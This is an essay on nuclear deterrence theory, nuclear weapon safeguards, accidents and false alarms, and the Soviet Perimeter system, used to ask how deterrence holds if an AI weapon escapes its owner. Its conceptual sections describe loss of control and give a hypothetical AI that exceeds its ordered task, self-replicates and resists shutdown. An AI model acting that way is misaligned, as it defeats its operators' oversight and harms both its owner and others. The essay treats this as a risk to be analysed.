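# Nuclear deterrence and AI that may escape its owner's control

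## Nuclear deterrence, and what it means for an AI to escape its owner

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. It has shaped relations between nuclear-armed states since the early Cold War, and it rests on the assumption that a bomb does nothing until its owner gives an order, which the owner can withhold. Some writers on security now ask how much of this reasoning still applies if the weapon is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that may act without orders, or against them, and may harm the country that built it as well as that country's rivals.

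### How deterrence works

The economist Thomas Schelling did much to shape deterrence theory. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes deterrence as influencing another party's choices through its expectations of how one will respond. An opponent who is deterred could still act, but decides not to because he expects to lose more than he would gain.

Strategists distinguish two ways to deter an attacker. Deterrence by denial makes an attack look unlikely to succeed, for instance through fortifications or missile defences, so that the attacker expects to gain nothing despite great effort. Deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty for attacking but leaves the attack possible. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling notes that a threat to kill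 a hundred million people does nothing to stop a Soviet attack already under way. The threat can only work beforehand, by influencing whoever would order the attack. He contrasts this power to hurt with brute force, which works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. The power to hurt requires a victim with something to lose, and it is most successful when nobody has to use it.

For punishment to deter a nuclear attack, the victim must still be able to deliver it after being hit. This ability is called a second-strike capability. When both sides have one, the result is mutual assured destruction, in which whoever attacks first is destroyed as well. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why this arrangement might be fairly safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts from the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer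 make other states less safe. Second-strike forces ease this problem because both sides can have them at once. They are also cheap (by Jervis's figure, deterring a direct attack cost the United States less than one percent of its national product), and they remain effective across wide variations in the rival's forces. In a crisis, neither side gains by striking first, which strategists call strategic stability.

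A forum post on Schelling's book, *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, uses two gunslingers to illustrate a standoff without a guaranteed second strike. Each expects to die if the other draws first, so each has reason to shoot as soon as he suspects the other is about to, or suspects that the other suspects him. A guaranteed second strike removes that pressure, but counterintuitively, it also means that protecting a population can be destabilising. Jervis explains that a state that could shield its cities, or destroy the rival's missiles on the ground, would no longer have its population held hostage and could start changing the status quo. Agreements limiting anti-missile defences were made partly to prevent this.

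Deterrence requires both weapons and an opponent who believes the threat to use them. Some threats are easier to believe than others. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the 1966 book, observes that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, but Frenchmen did doubt that America would fire missiles at Russia on behalf of France. A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the side that makes it. A person can stop a truck by walking out in front of it, if the driver believes they will stay there. States often make such threats believable by giving up their own ways of backing down.

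A deterrent threat must come with a promise to withhold the harm from an opponent who complies. This promise is called assurance, and it gets less attention than the threat. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if it also means that the other man won't be shot if he stops. In 1960 Schelling left open whether a threatener must guarantee to hold back, but by 1966 he argued that any coercive threat requires a matching assurance.

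A little arithmetic shows why. Let G be what the opponent gains by acting and C the cost to him of the threatened harm. Let p be the chance that the harm arrives if he acts, and q the chance that it arrives even if he behaves. He does better by behaving only when

(p − q) × C > G.

Suppose G is 30, C is 100 and p is one half. If good behaviour keeps him safe (q = 0), the left side is 50 and the threat deters him. If he faces a 30 percent chance of the harm even when he behaves well, the left side drops to 20 and he gains by acting, although the threat is as severe and credible as before. (This assumes a calculating, risk-neutral opponent, which real leaders may not be.) Schelling makes the same point about surprise attack, arguing that an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to do what the threat was meant to deter, and to do it sooner.

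Schelling also distinguished deterrence from compellence, and the difference matters for AI projects that are already running. Deterrence is meant to keep an opponent from starting something, so the threatener can prepare the threat and wait, preferably forever. Compellence is meant to force an opponent to do something, so it needs a deadline, a definition of how much is enough, and usually a first move by the threatener. Making someone stop what he is already doing is somewhat like compellence, and the assurances are harder to demonstrate in advance.

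### Five assumptions about the weapon and its owner

These arguments depend on several assumptions about weapons and the people who hold them. The numbering is reconstructed from what Schelling and Jervis wrote.

1. The weapon acts only on its owner's order. The deterrer has to convince an opponent that the response depends on what the opponent does. That is hard to promise on behalf of a weapon whose behaviour does not depend on the owner.

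2. The damage falls where the owner chooses. Retaliation is a price on attack because it lands on the attacker. Schelling allows for threats that would hurt the threatener too, but the opponent must still expect to be hurt for what he did.

3. The owner can withhold the harm if the rival complies. This is the assurance, the q in the arithmetic above.

4. The rival can identify the threatener and bargain with him. Schelling requires the victim to know what is wanted of him. The two sides also need some common interest, if only in avoiding a disaster for both.

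5. The people or systems making the decisions value their own survival. A driver who bluffs his way through a junction hopes that the other driver cares about his limbs, sees him coming and has control of his own car. "The threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle," Schelling adds.

Nuclear weapons never satisfied all five perfectly, since they have had accidents and fallout drifts. But AI differs from them in kind, as the defence analyst Iskander Rehman argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Even the Cold War fear of a doomsday machine going off by mistake, he writes, concerned a rudimentary object, and nobody had to worry that it might have a will of its own.

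### What counts as an escape

Rehman's comparison depends on what AI researchers call the alignment problem, which he describes as ensuring that a superintelligent agent's values and actions stay compatible with a state's objectives. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Loss of control means that a system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Here, an escape is a loss of control in which the system acts against or beyond its owner's orders and the owner cannot readily recall it. The owner may be a government or a company.

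These terms overlap but are not the same. A misaligned system may be harmless in a laboratory because its operators can still switch it off, and a system of modest ability may escape and do modest damage. The larger fears concern superintelligence (ASI), which is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

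An AI weapon can cause harm in at least four ways, and arguments about deterrence go wrong when they switch from one to another. The examples here are invented.

Deliberate use is the familiar case. For example, a government orders its AI system to shut down a rival's power grid, and the system does it. The AI is an instrument, like a missile, and the rival knows, or may be able to find out, whom to hold responsible.

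An AI can escape its owner's control through theft or misuse by others. For example, a foreign intelligence service could copy the files that make up the system and use it against a third country. Someone still controls the stolen copy, but not the owner, and the victim may blame the wrong state.

No person or machine intends a malfunction. For example, an air-defence system might mistake an airliner for a missile and fire. The crew would then switch it off, engineers would look for the fault, and the next version should make the mistake less often.

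An escape might begin when operators order an AI system to test the security of one network. Without being told to, the system might also break into other networks, copy itself to computers the operators do not know about, and keep running there after they shut down the original.

Malfunction and escape overlap, since an engineer might call any unwanted behaviour a fault. The practical difference is that an escaped AI would try to get around people's attempts to stop it, whereas a faulty radar would not resist repair. Sabotage can also cause an escape. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Rehman raises the possibility that a rival who feeds false data to a military AI, meaning only to make it less effective, might damage the safeguards that keep it aligned. The resulting escape could harm both states.

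### Where the question came from

People in defence worried about losing control of their own technology before the current argument over superintelligence began. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, set out this worry in *Technology Roulette* (2018), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. American strategy sought technological superiority partly to strengthen deterrence. Danzig accepted the reasons for seeking superiority but pointed out that deterrence, which reduces attacks, does nothing to prevent accidents. Drawing on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems, he predicted that the American security establishment would, on a number of occasions, "lose control of what it creates".

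Danzig was concerned about other countries' mistakes as well as American ones. New technologies spread soon after they are invented, often to states with lower safety standards and less money for safety, and the number of interactions between complex systems grows as they spread. He therefore expected the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control, though he did not think anyone could reliably estimate that risk. He also thought the usual remedy, keeping "humans in the loop", offered a small and shrinking benefit. He wanted the military to plan for the consequences of failure and to design systems that fail less badly. His most demanding proposal was that the United States help its opponents keep control of their own technology, since an AI system or a pathogen that they released by accident could become an American problem too.

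Danzig's concept of loss of control is broader than escape. It covers accidents, sabotage and emergent effects, which are behaviours that arise from the interaction of parts without anyone designing them. None of these requires a machine with its own aims. A year later, a CNAS commentary (2019) warned that states racing to deploy unsafe AI endanger themselves as much as their opponents, but it dismissed any "robot uprising" as science fiction and attributed the real threat to humans. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) also listed loss of human control among the risks of military competition, along with the temptation to cut corners on testing.

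The argument changed in 2024, when prominent people began to urge a race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would bring a military advantage decisive enough to defeat rivals, including by preventing their nuclear retaliation. In November of that year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) replied that if the technology could overpower a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would also threaten the state that built it. Others proposed that states deter one another from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the project, which is known as mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). By 2026 Rendall and colleagues had listed loss of control alongside two much older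 dangers of an arms race, being overtaken and stumbling into war. They wrote that a state with superintelligence might come to dominate all the others, but that a superintelligence that escaped "might itself become the hierarch".

How likely any of this is remains in dispute. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and many estimates have moved earlier since. They also cite the philosopher David Thorstad as one of the strongest critics of the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their successors in ever faster cycles. Katzke and Futerman explicitly take no position on a separate question, how likely a very capable system is to turn against its owner's orders. The question for deterrence is therefore which parts of the old reasoning still hold if an AI weapon can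 escape. Someone who puts the chance of escape near zero could accept every step of the answer and still see little reason to change how states deter each other.

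## How nuclear states tried to make weapons obey, and where control failed

The first assumption listed above, that a weapon acts only on its owner's order, took decades of engineering to make roughly true. A government wants its nuclear weapons to work whenever it orders them to, even after a surprise attack has killed many of the people who would pass on the order, and never to work otherwise. Strategists call this the always/never problem, and the political scientist Peter Feaver examined it in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). The two demands conflict because each extra switch that must close before a bomb can explode is another part that could fail when the government gives a real order.

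Deterrence puts heavy demands on the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Scott Sagan, another political scientist, says American politicians asked their commanders to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year. He thinks the commanders "have been asked to do the impossible".

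The people who built and flew the weapons argued about how to balance safety against reliability. Sandia National Laboratories engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by the Sandia engineer Weaver, recounts that in the late 1950s Sandia wanted to add a safety switch to missile warheads, and the Army objected that another switch would make them less reliable. Declassified papers in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) record two views from 1959. General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, asked for "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other. Carl Carlson, a Sandia physicist, concluded that anyone who wanted useful weapons had to give up some safety, and that safety was a matter of "playing percentages".

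In early bombs, the nuclear material sat in a separate capsule that the crew inserted shortly before use. Without the capsule, a bomb could burn or blow up but could not produce a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s, manufacturers sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon. Sealed weapons were ready at once and could go on missiles, where nobody can insert a capsule in flight. But preventing an unwanted nuclear explosion now depended on switches instead of physical separation.

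### Four safeguards

The simplest safeguard is the two-person rule, under which nobody may handle or launch a nuclear weapon alone. A commentary in War on the Rocks, an online security journal, explains the rule's purpose by distinguishing the authority to use a weapon from the ability to use it. In most nuclear states, the people with the authority rank far above those with the ability. Dividing the ability among several people makes it more likely that a weapon will be used only on the order of someone with the authority to give it. The rule does not stop two people who agree to use a weapon without authorization, or who make the same mistake.

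A permissive action link is a coded lock on the weapon or its launcher. The crew cannot arm the weapon without a code, which higher command keeps until it gives the order. The lock also makes a stolen bomb much less useful to a thief. But if an attack kills the people who hold the codes, the weapon becomes useless to its owner too, which is another case of the always/never problem. A Department of Defense safety manual lists such coded controls among its "positive measures", alongside design features, procedures and guards.

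Environmental sensing devices close a circuit only when they detect the conditions of a real delivery, such as the acceleration of a launch or the air pressure at a set height. An accident tested these devices in December 1964 at a missile silo in South Dakota. While two airmen were repairing the security system, a small rocket near the top of a Minuteman missile fired, and the section carrying the warhead fell about 75 feet to the floor of the silo. The impact tore the batteries loose, and the arming devices never detected the sequence of events that a launch would have produced. Such devices are less useful on a bomber, because a bomb that falls from a disintegrating aircraft goes through many of the same conditions as one dropped on purpose.

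A nuclear weapon is one-point safe if detonating its conventional explosives at one spot causes an ordinary explosion with practically no nuclear yield. A crash or fire will probably set them off this way. To start a nuclear explosion, the explosives have to squeeze the nuclear material evenly, which takes precise timing.

### One in a billion, one in a million

Weaver describes an early Pentagon study of how safe nuclear weapons needed to be. It assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters, and recommended a limit of 1 in 100,000 per year for hydrogen bombs and 1 in 125 per year for atomic bombs. A second study put the chance of an accidental explosion for a weapon in storage at 1 in 10 million over its lifetime. For weapons loaded onto aircraft, it gave a one-in-five chance that a hydrogen bomb would explode each decade, and treated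 an atomic bomb explosion as certain. By the late 1960s, different agencies were quoting probabilities per weapon, per arsenal, per year or per lifetime, often without saying which.

In a letter of 14 March 1968, Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, set limits on the chance that faulty components cause a premature nuclear detonation. The limits are one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per weapon for each accident or other abnormal exposure. Both apply only until the weapon receives the first signal in the arming sequence. Weaver reproduces the letter's text, as does Wolfgang (2012) in another Sandia paper, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*. In Wolfgang's later wording, a detonation means any nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT. The National Security Archive instead gives the limit as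 an annual risk of one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more, but the letter as Weaver and Wolfgang quote it contains no annual figure.

The second limit covers only what happens after a bomber crashes, not how often bombers crash. An air force could meet it and still double its risk by doubling the number of flights.

Nobody could test whether a weapon met the limits. To be 95 percent confident that a part fails less than once in a million trials, an engineer would need about three million trials without a failure. Wolfgang notes that even tens or hundreds of thousands of test parts would be far more than anyone would ever build. Sandia's new safety group also found that its engineers had been wrong about basic things. The group assembled a "burned board room" of charred components to show visiting officials. Circuit boards had melted and shorted to the wrong places,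 and wires from opposite sides of a warhead had touched.

The group responded by relying less on statistics and more on parts whose behaviour in an accident engineers could predict. Metal barriers keep stray electricity away from the detonators. The arming signal has to pass through a "strong link", a switch that opens only for a long, specific pattern of pulses. Engineers chose the pattern because nothing in nature or in a damaged aircraft is likely to produce it. A wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. A "weak link" is a vital component that melts or breaks early in a fire, disabling the bomb before the barriers fail. Designers then put several such subsystems in series. If each fails once in a thousand accidents, and the failures are independent, two of them fail together once in a million. Weaver acknowledges that this calculation depends heavily on independence, which is hard to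 preserve as a design gets more complicated.

The military adopted this slowly. In 1990, more than twenty years after the proposal, only half of the American stockpile had it.

### Bombs that fell, burned or broke

On 24 January 1961 a B-52 on airborne alert broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed. The United States kept armed bombers in the air so that some would survive a surprise attack and could strike back. Two hydrogen bombs fell from the plane. On the first, the break-up of the aircraft pulled out the safing pins, the parachute opened and the arming sequence began. In a 1969 memo that the journalist Eric Schlosser later obtained, the Sandia engineer Parker Jones counted four safety mechanisms on the bomb. One had no effect in the air, and the break-up had defeated two more. The fourth, a low-voltage switch in the "safe" position, prevented a detonation.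 Jones pointed out that crews had flown other weapons with this kind of switch in the wrong position, because of shorted wires or human error.

The second bomb is less famous but in one way more worrying, because the switch that had saved the first bomb failed in this one. Its parachute did not open, so a timer never started the high-voltage battery, and the bomb broke apart on impact. The shock turned the switch to "armed", but it also wrecked the contacts inside the switch, which had to be intact for the bomb to go off. Sandia's analysts were also unhappy about the lanyards that had pulled out the first bomb's pins. Power had complained about them two years earlier, for operational reasons, and a programme to remove them was already under way.

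Airborne alert continued, and on 17 January 1966 a B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares, on the Spanish coast. Four of the eleven crewmen survived. The conventional explosives in two of the B-52's four bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered radioactive material, but neither bomb produced a nuclear explosion. American crews shipped about 1,400 tons of soil and plants to the United States, and the last bomb was not recovered from the sea until 7 April. On 21 January 1968 another B-52 crashed on the ice near the American base at Thule in Greenland. Fire destroyed its four bombs, which contaminated the ice but did not produce a nuclear explosion.

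The Pentagon ended airborne alert the next day, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). The Department of Defense later also cited the rising cost of the flights and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack. The accidents may have mattered less than the fact that bombers no longer had to be in the air to meet the "always" requirement.

Missiles also had accidents. In September 1980 a repairman in a Titan II silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket from a wrench. It fell seventy feet, bounced and punctured a fuel tank. Eight and a half hours later the fuel vapour exploded, killing one person and injuring others. Searchers found the warhead intact. Weaver also describes a 2008 fire that burned through cables leading to the missile in a Minuteman silo at F. E. Warren Air Force Base. The fire went out by itself, and nobody knew about it until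 a crew came to check a faulty sensor five days later.

### Attacks that were not happening

Control can also fail when the information a government would base its order on is wrong, even if the weapon does exactly what it is told. In October 1960, an American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack.

The best-known false alarm came on 9 November 1979, when screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that software simulating an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers when its output "was inexplicably transferred" to the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the fault. This corrects the usual account, repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that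 Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Separate radars and satellites detected no missiles, and the scare lasted six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Tension between the United States and the Soviet Union was fairly low that week, which helped people to doubt the screens.

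A month earlier, on 3 October, a warning system had reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. William Odom, the White House aide who took the call about it, wonders in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) how he should have used the four or five minutes that seemed to remain.

On 3 June 1980 the warning messages began to report incoming missiles again. They normally carried a row of zeros for the number of launches, and some of the zeros had turned into twos, so that command posts read first 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The warning sensors again showed nothing, and commanders stood the crews down. The Pentagon blamed a computer chip worth 46 cents and badly designed messages. A White House memo records an almost identical signal on the afternoon of 6 June, when some crews again started their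 engines. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Carter that NORAD had not managed to make the suspect chip fail again in tests. He warned that some unrelated fault might cause another false alert one day, but he promised that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible act. (Soviet designers would go partly the other way in the 1980s, with a semi-automatic system for retaliation.)

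The Soviet Union had its own alarm on 26 September 1983. Its satellites reported several American Minuteman missiles on the way, and Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty near Moscow, received repeated launch warnings (UPI, 2019). He judged them false and reported a malfunction. Petrov later explained that a real first strike would hardly consist of a handful of missiles, though he could not have been sure. A mistake would have been especially dangerous that year. Soviet documents collected by the National Security Archive (2018) show that spies had orders not to miss signs of a coming attack, and that senior officials, to varying degrees, feared a Western first strike that autumn.

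The problem continued after the Cold War. On 25 January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast on a path that resembled that of a missile from an American submarine. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had given notice of the launch weeks before, but the radar crews had not received it. President Boris Yeltsin said afterwards that he had activated his nuclear briefcase, which he could use to authorise a strike. Within minutes, tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Analysts still disagree about how close Russia came to ordering a strike.

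### Weapons in the wrong place

At the end of August 2007, an American crew flew six cruise missiles with live nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, believing that the missiles carried none. Nobody noticed that the warheads were missing for about a day and a half. Several groups of people had each skipped the check that would have caught the error, and any rule that relies on a second person to catch mistakes can fail this way. No lock failed, and the weapons were never close to exploding. They were back under guard only after a ground crew at Barksdale inspected them properly.

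On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile into Pakistan, also a nuclear power. The missile crashed near the town of Mian Channu and killed no one. India first blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance and later dismissed three air force officers for not following procedure. India did not stop the missile in flight, and the incident went no further because Pakistan chose not to retaliate.

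### What the record can settle

The official list of American nuclear weapons accidents covers 1950 to 1980 and has 32 entries. The Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981) reprints it with notes in which the Pentagon says that no accident caused even a partial nuclear detonation. In *How Many Broken Arrows?*, Maggelet and Oskins (2014) trace the official count from 17 in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and then to 32, and point out that it still omits four failed Thor missile launches in 1962. The count also depends on how the Pentagon defines an accident. When a warhead came off a missile aboard a Navy ship in 1966 and fell eight feet, the Pentagon classed this as an "incident" and left it out. The William J. Perry Project's *Nuclear Accidents* cites a 1970s study that found at least 1,200 American weapons were involved in incidents of some kind between 1950 and 1968.

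If the 32 accidents are treated as identical trials, none of which ended in a nuclear explosion, the true chance of an explosion per accident could still be as high as 9 percent without making that record surprising (the 95 percent limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials). Counting the 1,200 weapons instead lowers the ceiling to 0.25 percent, which is still 2,500 times the limit Walske set for accidents. Even that ceiling is too low, since many of the early bombs had no capsule in them and could not have produced a nuclear explosion. Rowan, in *A Perfect Record*, lists this among several difficulties in estimating the risk of an event that has never happened, and adds that the calculation may miss human error altogether.

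The range is wider still for nuclear war. The engineer Martin Hellman compares two annual failure rates for deterrence: one in a hundred million, which he would accept, and one percent, at which a child born today would more likely than not experience a nuclear war. No nuclear war occurred in the 77 years between the first Soviet test in 1949 and 2026. The chance of such a run at one percent per year is about 46 percent, so it is hardly evidence against a rate that Hellman considers intolerable.

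The record is even harder to interpret because only survivors can examine it, though this is a bigger problem for wars than for accidents. If the bomb at Goldsboro had exploded, plenty of people would have survived to record it, so the lack of any such explosion in the record is some evidence about the risk of accidents. A full nuclear war might leave few historians. People looking back would see a series of alarms that came to nothing whether their world had been safe or just lucky.

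In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan tried to get around this by studying the near misses themselves. He compared two theories of organisations. Normal-accident theory, from the sociologist Charles Perrow, holds that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody foresees and whose processes run too fast for anyone to step in. Adding safety devices may not help, since each is another part that can interact with the rest. High-reliability theorists, who had studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, among other things, were more hopeful. They thought that organisations can run dangerous technology with very few serious failures if leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from mistakes. Nuclear weapons looked like a hard case for Perrow's theory because their safety record seemed so good, but Sagan found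 more support for it than for high-reliability theory.

Much of what happened fits Sagan's reading. A test of the warning system set off the 1979 alarm. After a B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb on South Carolina in 1958, crews were ordered to lock their bombs in place. The Center for Defense Information notes that this prevented accidental drops but made a crash more dangerous. Learning was slow and sometimes went backwards. In the mid-1970s Sandia's experts reported that they could not show how unsafe a weapon was under some accident conditions. Senior officials replied, in effect, that there was time for more studies because none had gone off. Sagan also observes that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a wrong tape, which let them avoid questioning how they had designed the system.

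There is also evidence that controls worked and improved. In both 1979 and 1980, independent sensors contradicted the computers, as backups should. NORAD launched fighters the first time but not the second, which suggests that people had learned from the first incident. Modern warheads are also much safer than the Goldsboro bombs. At a workshop of specialists in 2012, one participant said that warhead safety "is not something I lose sleep over", and Weaver reports that most of the others agreed.

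On balance, the record discredits the people who said that an accident could not happen. In 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the probability of an inadvertent nuclear detonation "approaches zero", and the Goldsboro accident happened less than three years later. The record also counts against the idea that organisations reliably learn from near misses. It cannot show whether good management could prevent disaster indefinitely, which is the two theories' main disagreement. Sagan notes that the false alarms might have ended worse if they had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis, but there is no way to test this.

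### Weapons that did not try, and people who did not obey

The safety engineering in all these cases depends on the weapon not trying to go off. A strong link is safe because fire, lightning and broken wiring do not search for the right code. Engineers can multiply two one-in-a-thousand chances of failure to get one in a million because a fire that gets past the first barrier does not then look for a way past the second. If something were trying to get through, the failures would no longer be independent, and the one-in-a-million figure would no longer mean much.

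The designers did think about intent. Carlson's 1959 survey covered sabotage, "psychotic actions" and overzealous officers. But they considered only the intent of people, not of the bomb itself, and people can be watched, searched, paired with a colleague or denied a code.

Nuclear states had to guard against people and also rely on them. The two-person rule and the coded locks exist because an individual might act without orders. But Brown's "human safeguards" were people prepared to disbelieve a machine, and Petrov went further than Brown's officers had to. His job was to pass warnings up to commanders who expected an attack, and he told them the warning was wrong before he could prove it. This may or may not count as disobedience in the strict sense, but an officer who obeyed as strictly as the bombs were meant to would have reported what the screen showed.

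## Threats that depend on losing some control

The engineers who locked and guarded nuclear weapons wanted to leave as little as possible to chance, but deterrence theory never required perfect control, and one of its best-known arguments works only if control is incomplete.

The argument starts from French doubts about American missiles. Under mutual assured destruction, neither side can credibly threaten to start a nuclear war over a distant city. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, asks why the two arsenals don't cancel each other out, leaving neither side able to pressure the other.

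In 1960 Schelling described the "threat that leaves something to chance". He writes that a threatener usually has to say that he will act. If he says only that he may, he admits that he still has a choice, and the opponent will expect him to choose survival. The exception is a threat whose outcome the threatener does not fully control. For example, a government that sends troops towards a blockaded city creates a risk of nuclear war through accident, panic or misunderstanding. It doesn't have to claim that it would choose such a war, and the opponent can believe in the risk because nobody has to decide to carry out the threat.

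Schelling defines brinkmanship as the deliberate creation of a recognisable risk of war that one does not completely control. He gives the example of two people in a rowing boat. If one says he will drown them both unless the other rows, the other won't believe him, but may well row if he starts rocking the boat. Schelling pictures the brink as a slope that gets steeper, where a person may slip despite his best efforts and drag down whoever is roped to him.

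### How much risk, and who gives way

If each round of a crisis carries an independent 2 percent risk of nuclear war, the chance of getting through ten rounds without one is 0.98^10, or about 82 percent, so the total risk is about 18 percent. No sane government would choose nuclear war, but it might accept another 2 percent risk of one for something it cares about.

Powell turns this into a formal model. He defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of disaster it would run in order to prevail. Let w be the value of prevailing, s the cost of giving in and d the cost of the disaster. A state that runs a risk r and then prevails can expect w(1 − r) − dr, while giving in brings it −s. Holding on is worthwhile as long as r is no greater than

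R = (w + s) / (w + d).

Two hypothetical states would each lose 190 in a nuclear war. The first puts both w and s at 10, so its resolve is 20/200, or 10 percent. The second cares twice as much about the dispute and puts both at 20, so its resolve is 40/210, or about 19 percent. At a 2 percent risk of war per round, the first would accept at most five rounds and the second ten. The first state should therefore yield first. If it knows the figures, it should yield before the first round, because holding out would expose it to five rounds of danger and it would lose the dispute anyway.

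Powell compares this to an unusual auction in which the higher bidder wins but both bidders pay the lower bid. Each side bids by accepting risk, and the crisis lasts until the less resolute side drops out. Because the loser runs the risk too, a side that is sure it will lose does not bid, so crises occur only when each side thinks it may be the more resolute. As the crisis goes on, each side learns that the other is more resolute than it had thought.

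States in the model are fairly cautious. In one illustration, each believes there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10 percent or less. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent, because holding out longer adds danger without guaranteeing that the other side will quit. Powell calls such figures merely suggestive, but he uses the states' caution to answer critics who think brinkmanship requires reckless leaders. The original model leaves out military strength almost entirely. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, adds a trade-off between power and risk, and finds that a challenger uses less force when the defender is likely to have more resolve.

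It is harder to establish whether governments really lose control this way. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Powell cites, concluded that leading American officials in the Cuban missile crisis thought nuclear war could start without anyone deliberately choosing it, and that they accepted some of that risk. But he also argued that the standard precedent, the supposed loss of control in July 1914, has little basis in fact. RJISSF's *Policy Roundtable II-5* takes up this objection. If the leaders of 1914 mostly chose their war, inadvertent war may be rarer than Schelling's theory suggests, and a rival who thinks so has less reason to back down.

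### Machines that retaliate by themselves

Schelling also imagined a small black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day, with a known probability of setting off total war. The box keeps running until the rival complies, and its owner cannot stop it. Schelling notes that the more automatic the box is, the less reason the rival has to test the owner's nerve. But the risk begins as soon as the owner switches the box on, so a large daily probability would defeat the purpose, because war might come before the rival had time to comply.

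In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described a fully automated deterrent, a doomsday machine that could destroy all human life. A computer would set it off if an enemy crossed a stated line. The enemy could not hope that the machine's owner would lose his nerve, because the owner would have no further part in the decision. Kahn meant the machine as a thought experiment and rejected it because a single failure would kill too many people and nobody could step in.

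The Soviet Union built a partly similar system, Perimeter, also known as the dead hand, so that missiles could be launched in retaliation even if an attack had killed the leadership. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gave the first public account of Perimeter, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it.

By Blair's account, the General Staff would activate the system in a crisis by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the codes that unlocked the missiles. If the station's instruments then lost contact with the General Staff and detected nuclear explosions nearby, its equipment would put together a launch order on its own and transmit it to special rockets up to 600 miles away. These rockets would take off automatically and fly for about thirty minutes, broadcasting firing signals to the nuclear missiles below, which would launch without any action by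 their crews. The Soviets tested this sequence on 13 November 1984, and a missile in Kazakhstan launched on a signal from one of these rockets.

Accounts differ on how much the system left to people. Blair describes a small team carrying out mechanical steps, with everything else automated. In a later *Wired* report by Nicholas Thompson, summarised by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, one man in a bunker with a launch button makes the final decision. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* also describes a duty officer making the decision, who might be a junior officer aged 25. It adds that the system would shut itself down if the General Staff stayed in contact and perhaps 15 minutes to an hour passed without further signs of attack.

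These accounts are not fully independent, because Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer, gave key details to Blair and was also one of Thompson's sources. In all of them, people had to switch the system on and someone had to be in the bunker. It is unclear from the accounts whether that person could refuse, as Petrov in effect did in 1983.

Perimeter may have been meant more to restrain Soviet leaders than to threaten the Americans. Yarynich and another Soviet insider describe this purpose in a *Wired* report quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who received a doubtful warning could switch on Perimeter and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real and killed him. This would have been useful because so many warnings were false. Perimeter could serve this purpose in secret, but it could deter the Americans only if they knew about it. Yarynich thought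 it "utter stupidity" to hide the system from the adversary it was supposed to deter, according to a tribute in West Hawaii Today (2012).

The United States relied on people for the same purpose. Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership and bombs were exploding on American soil.

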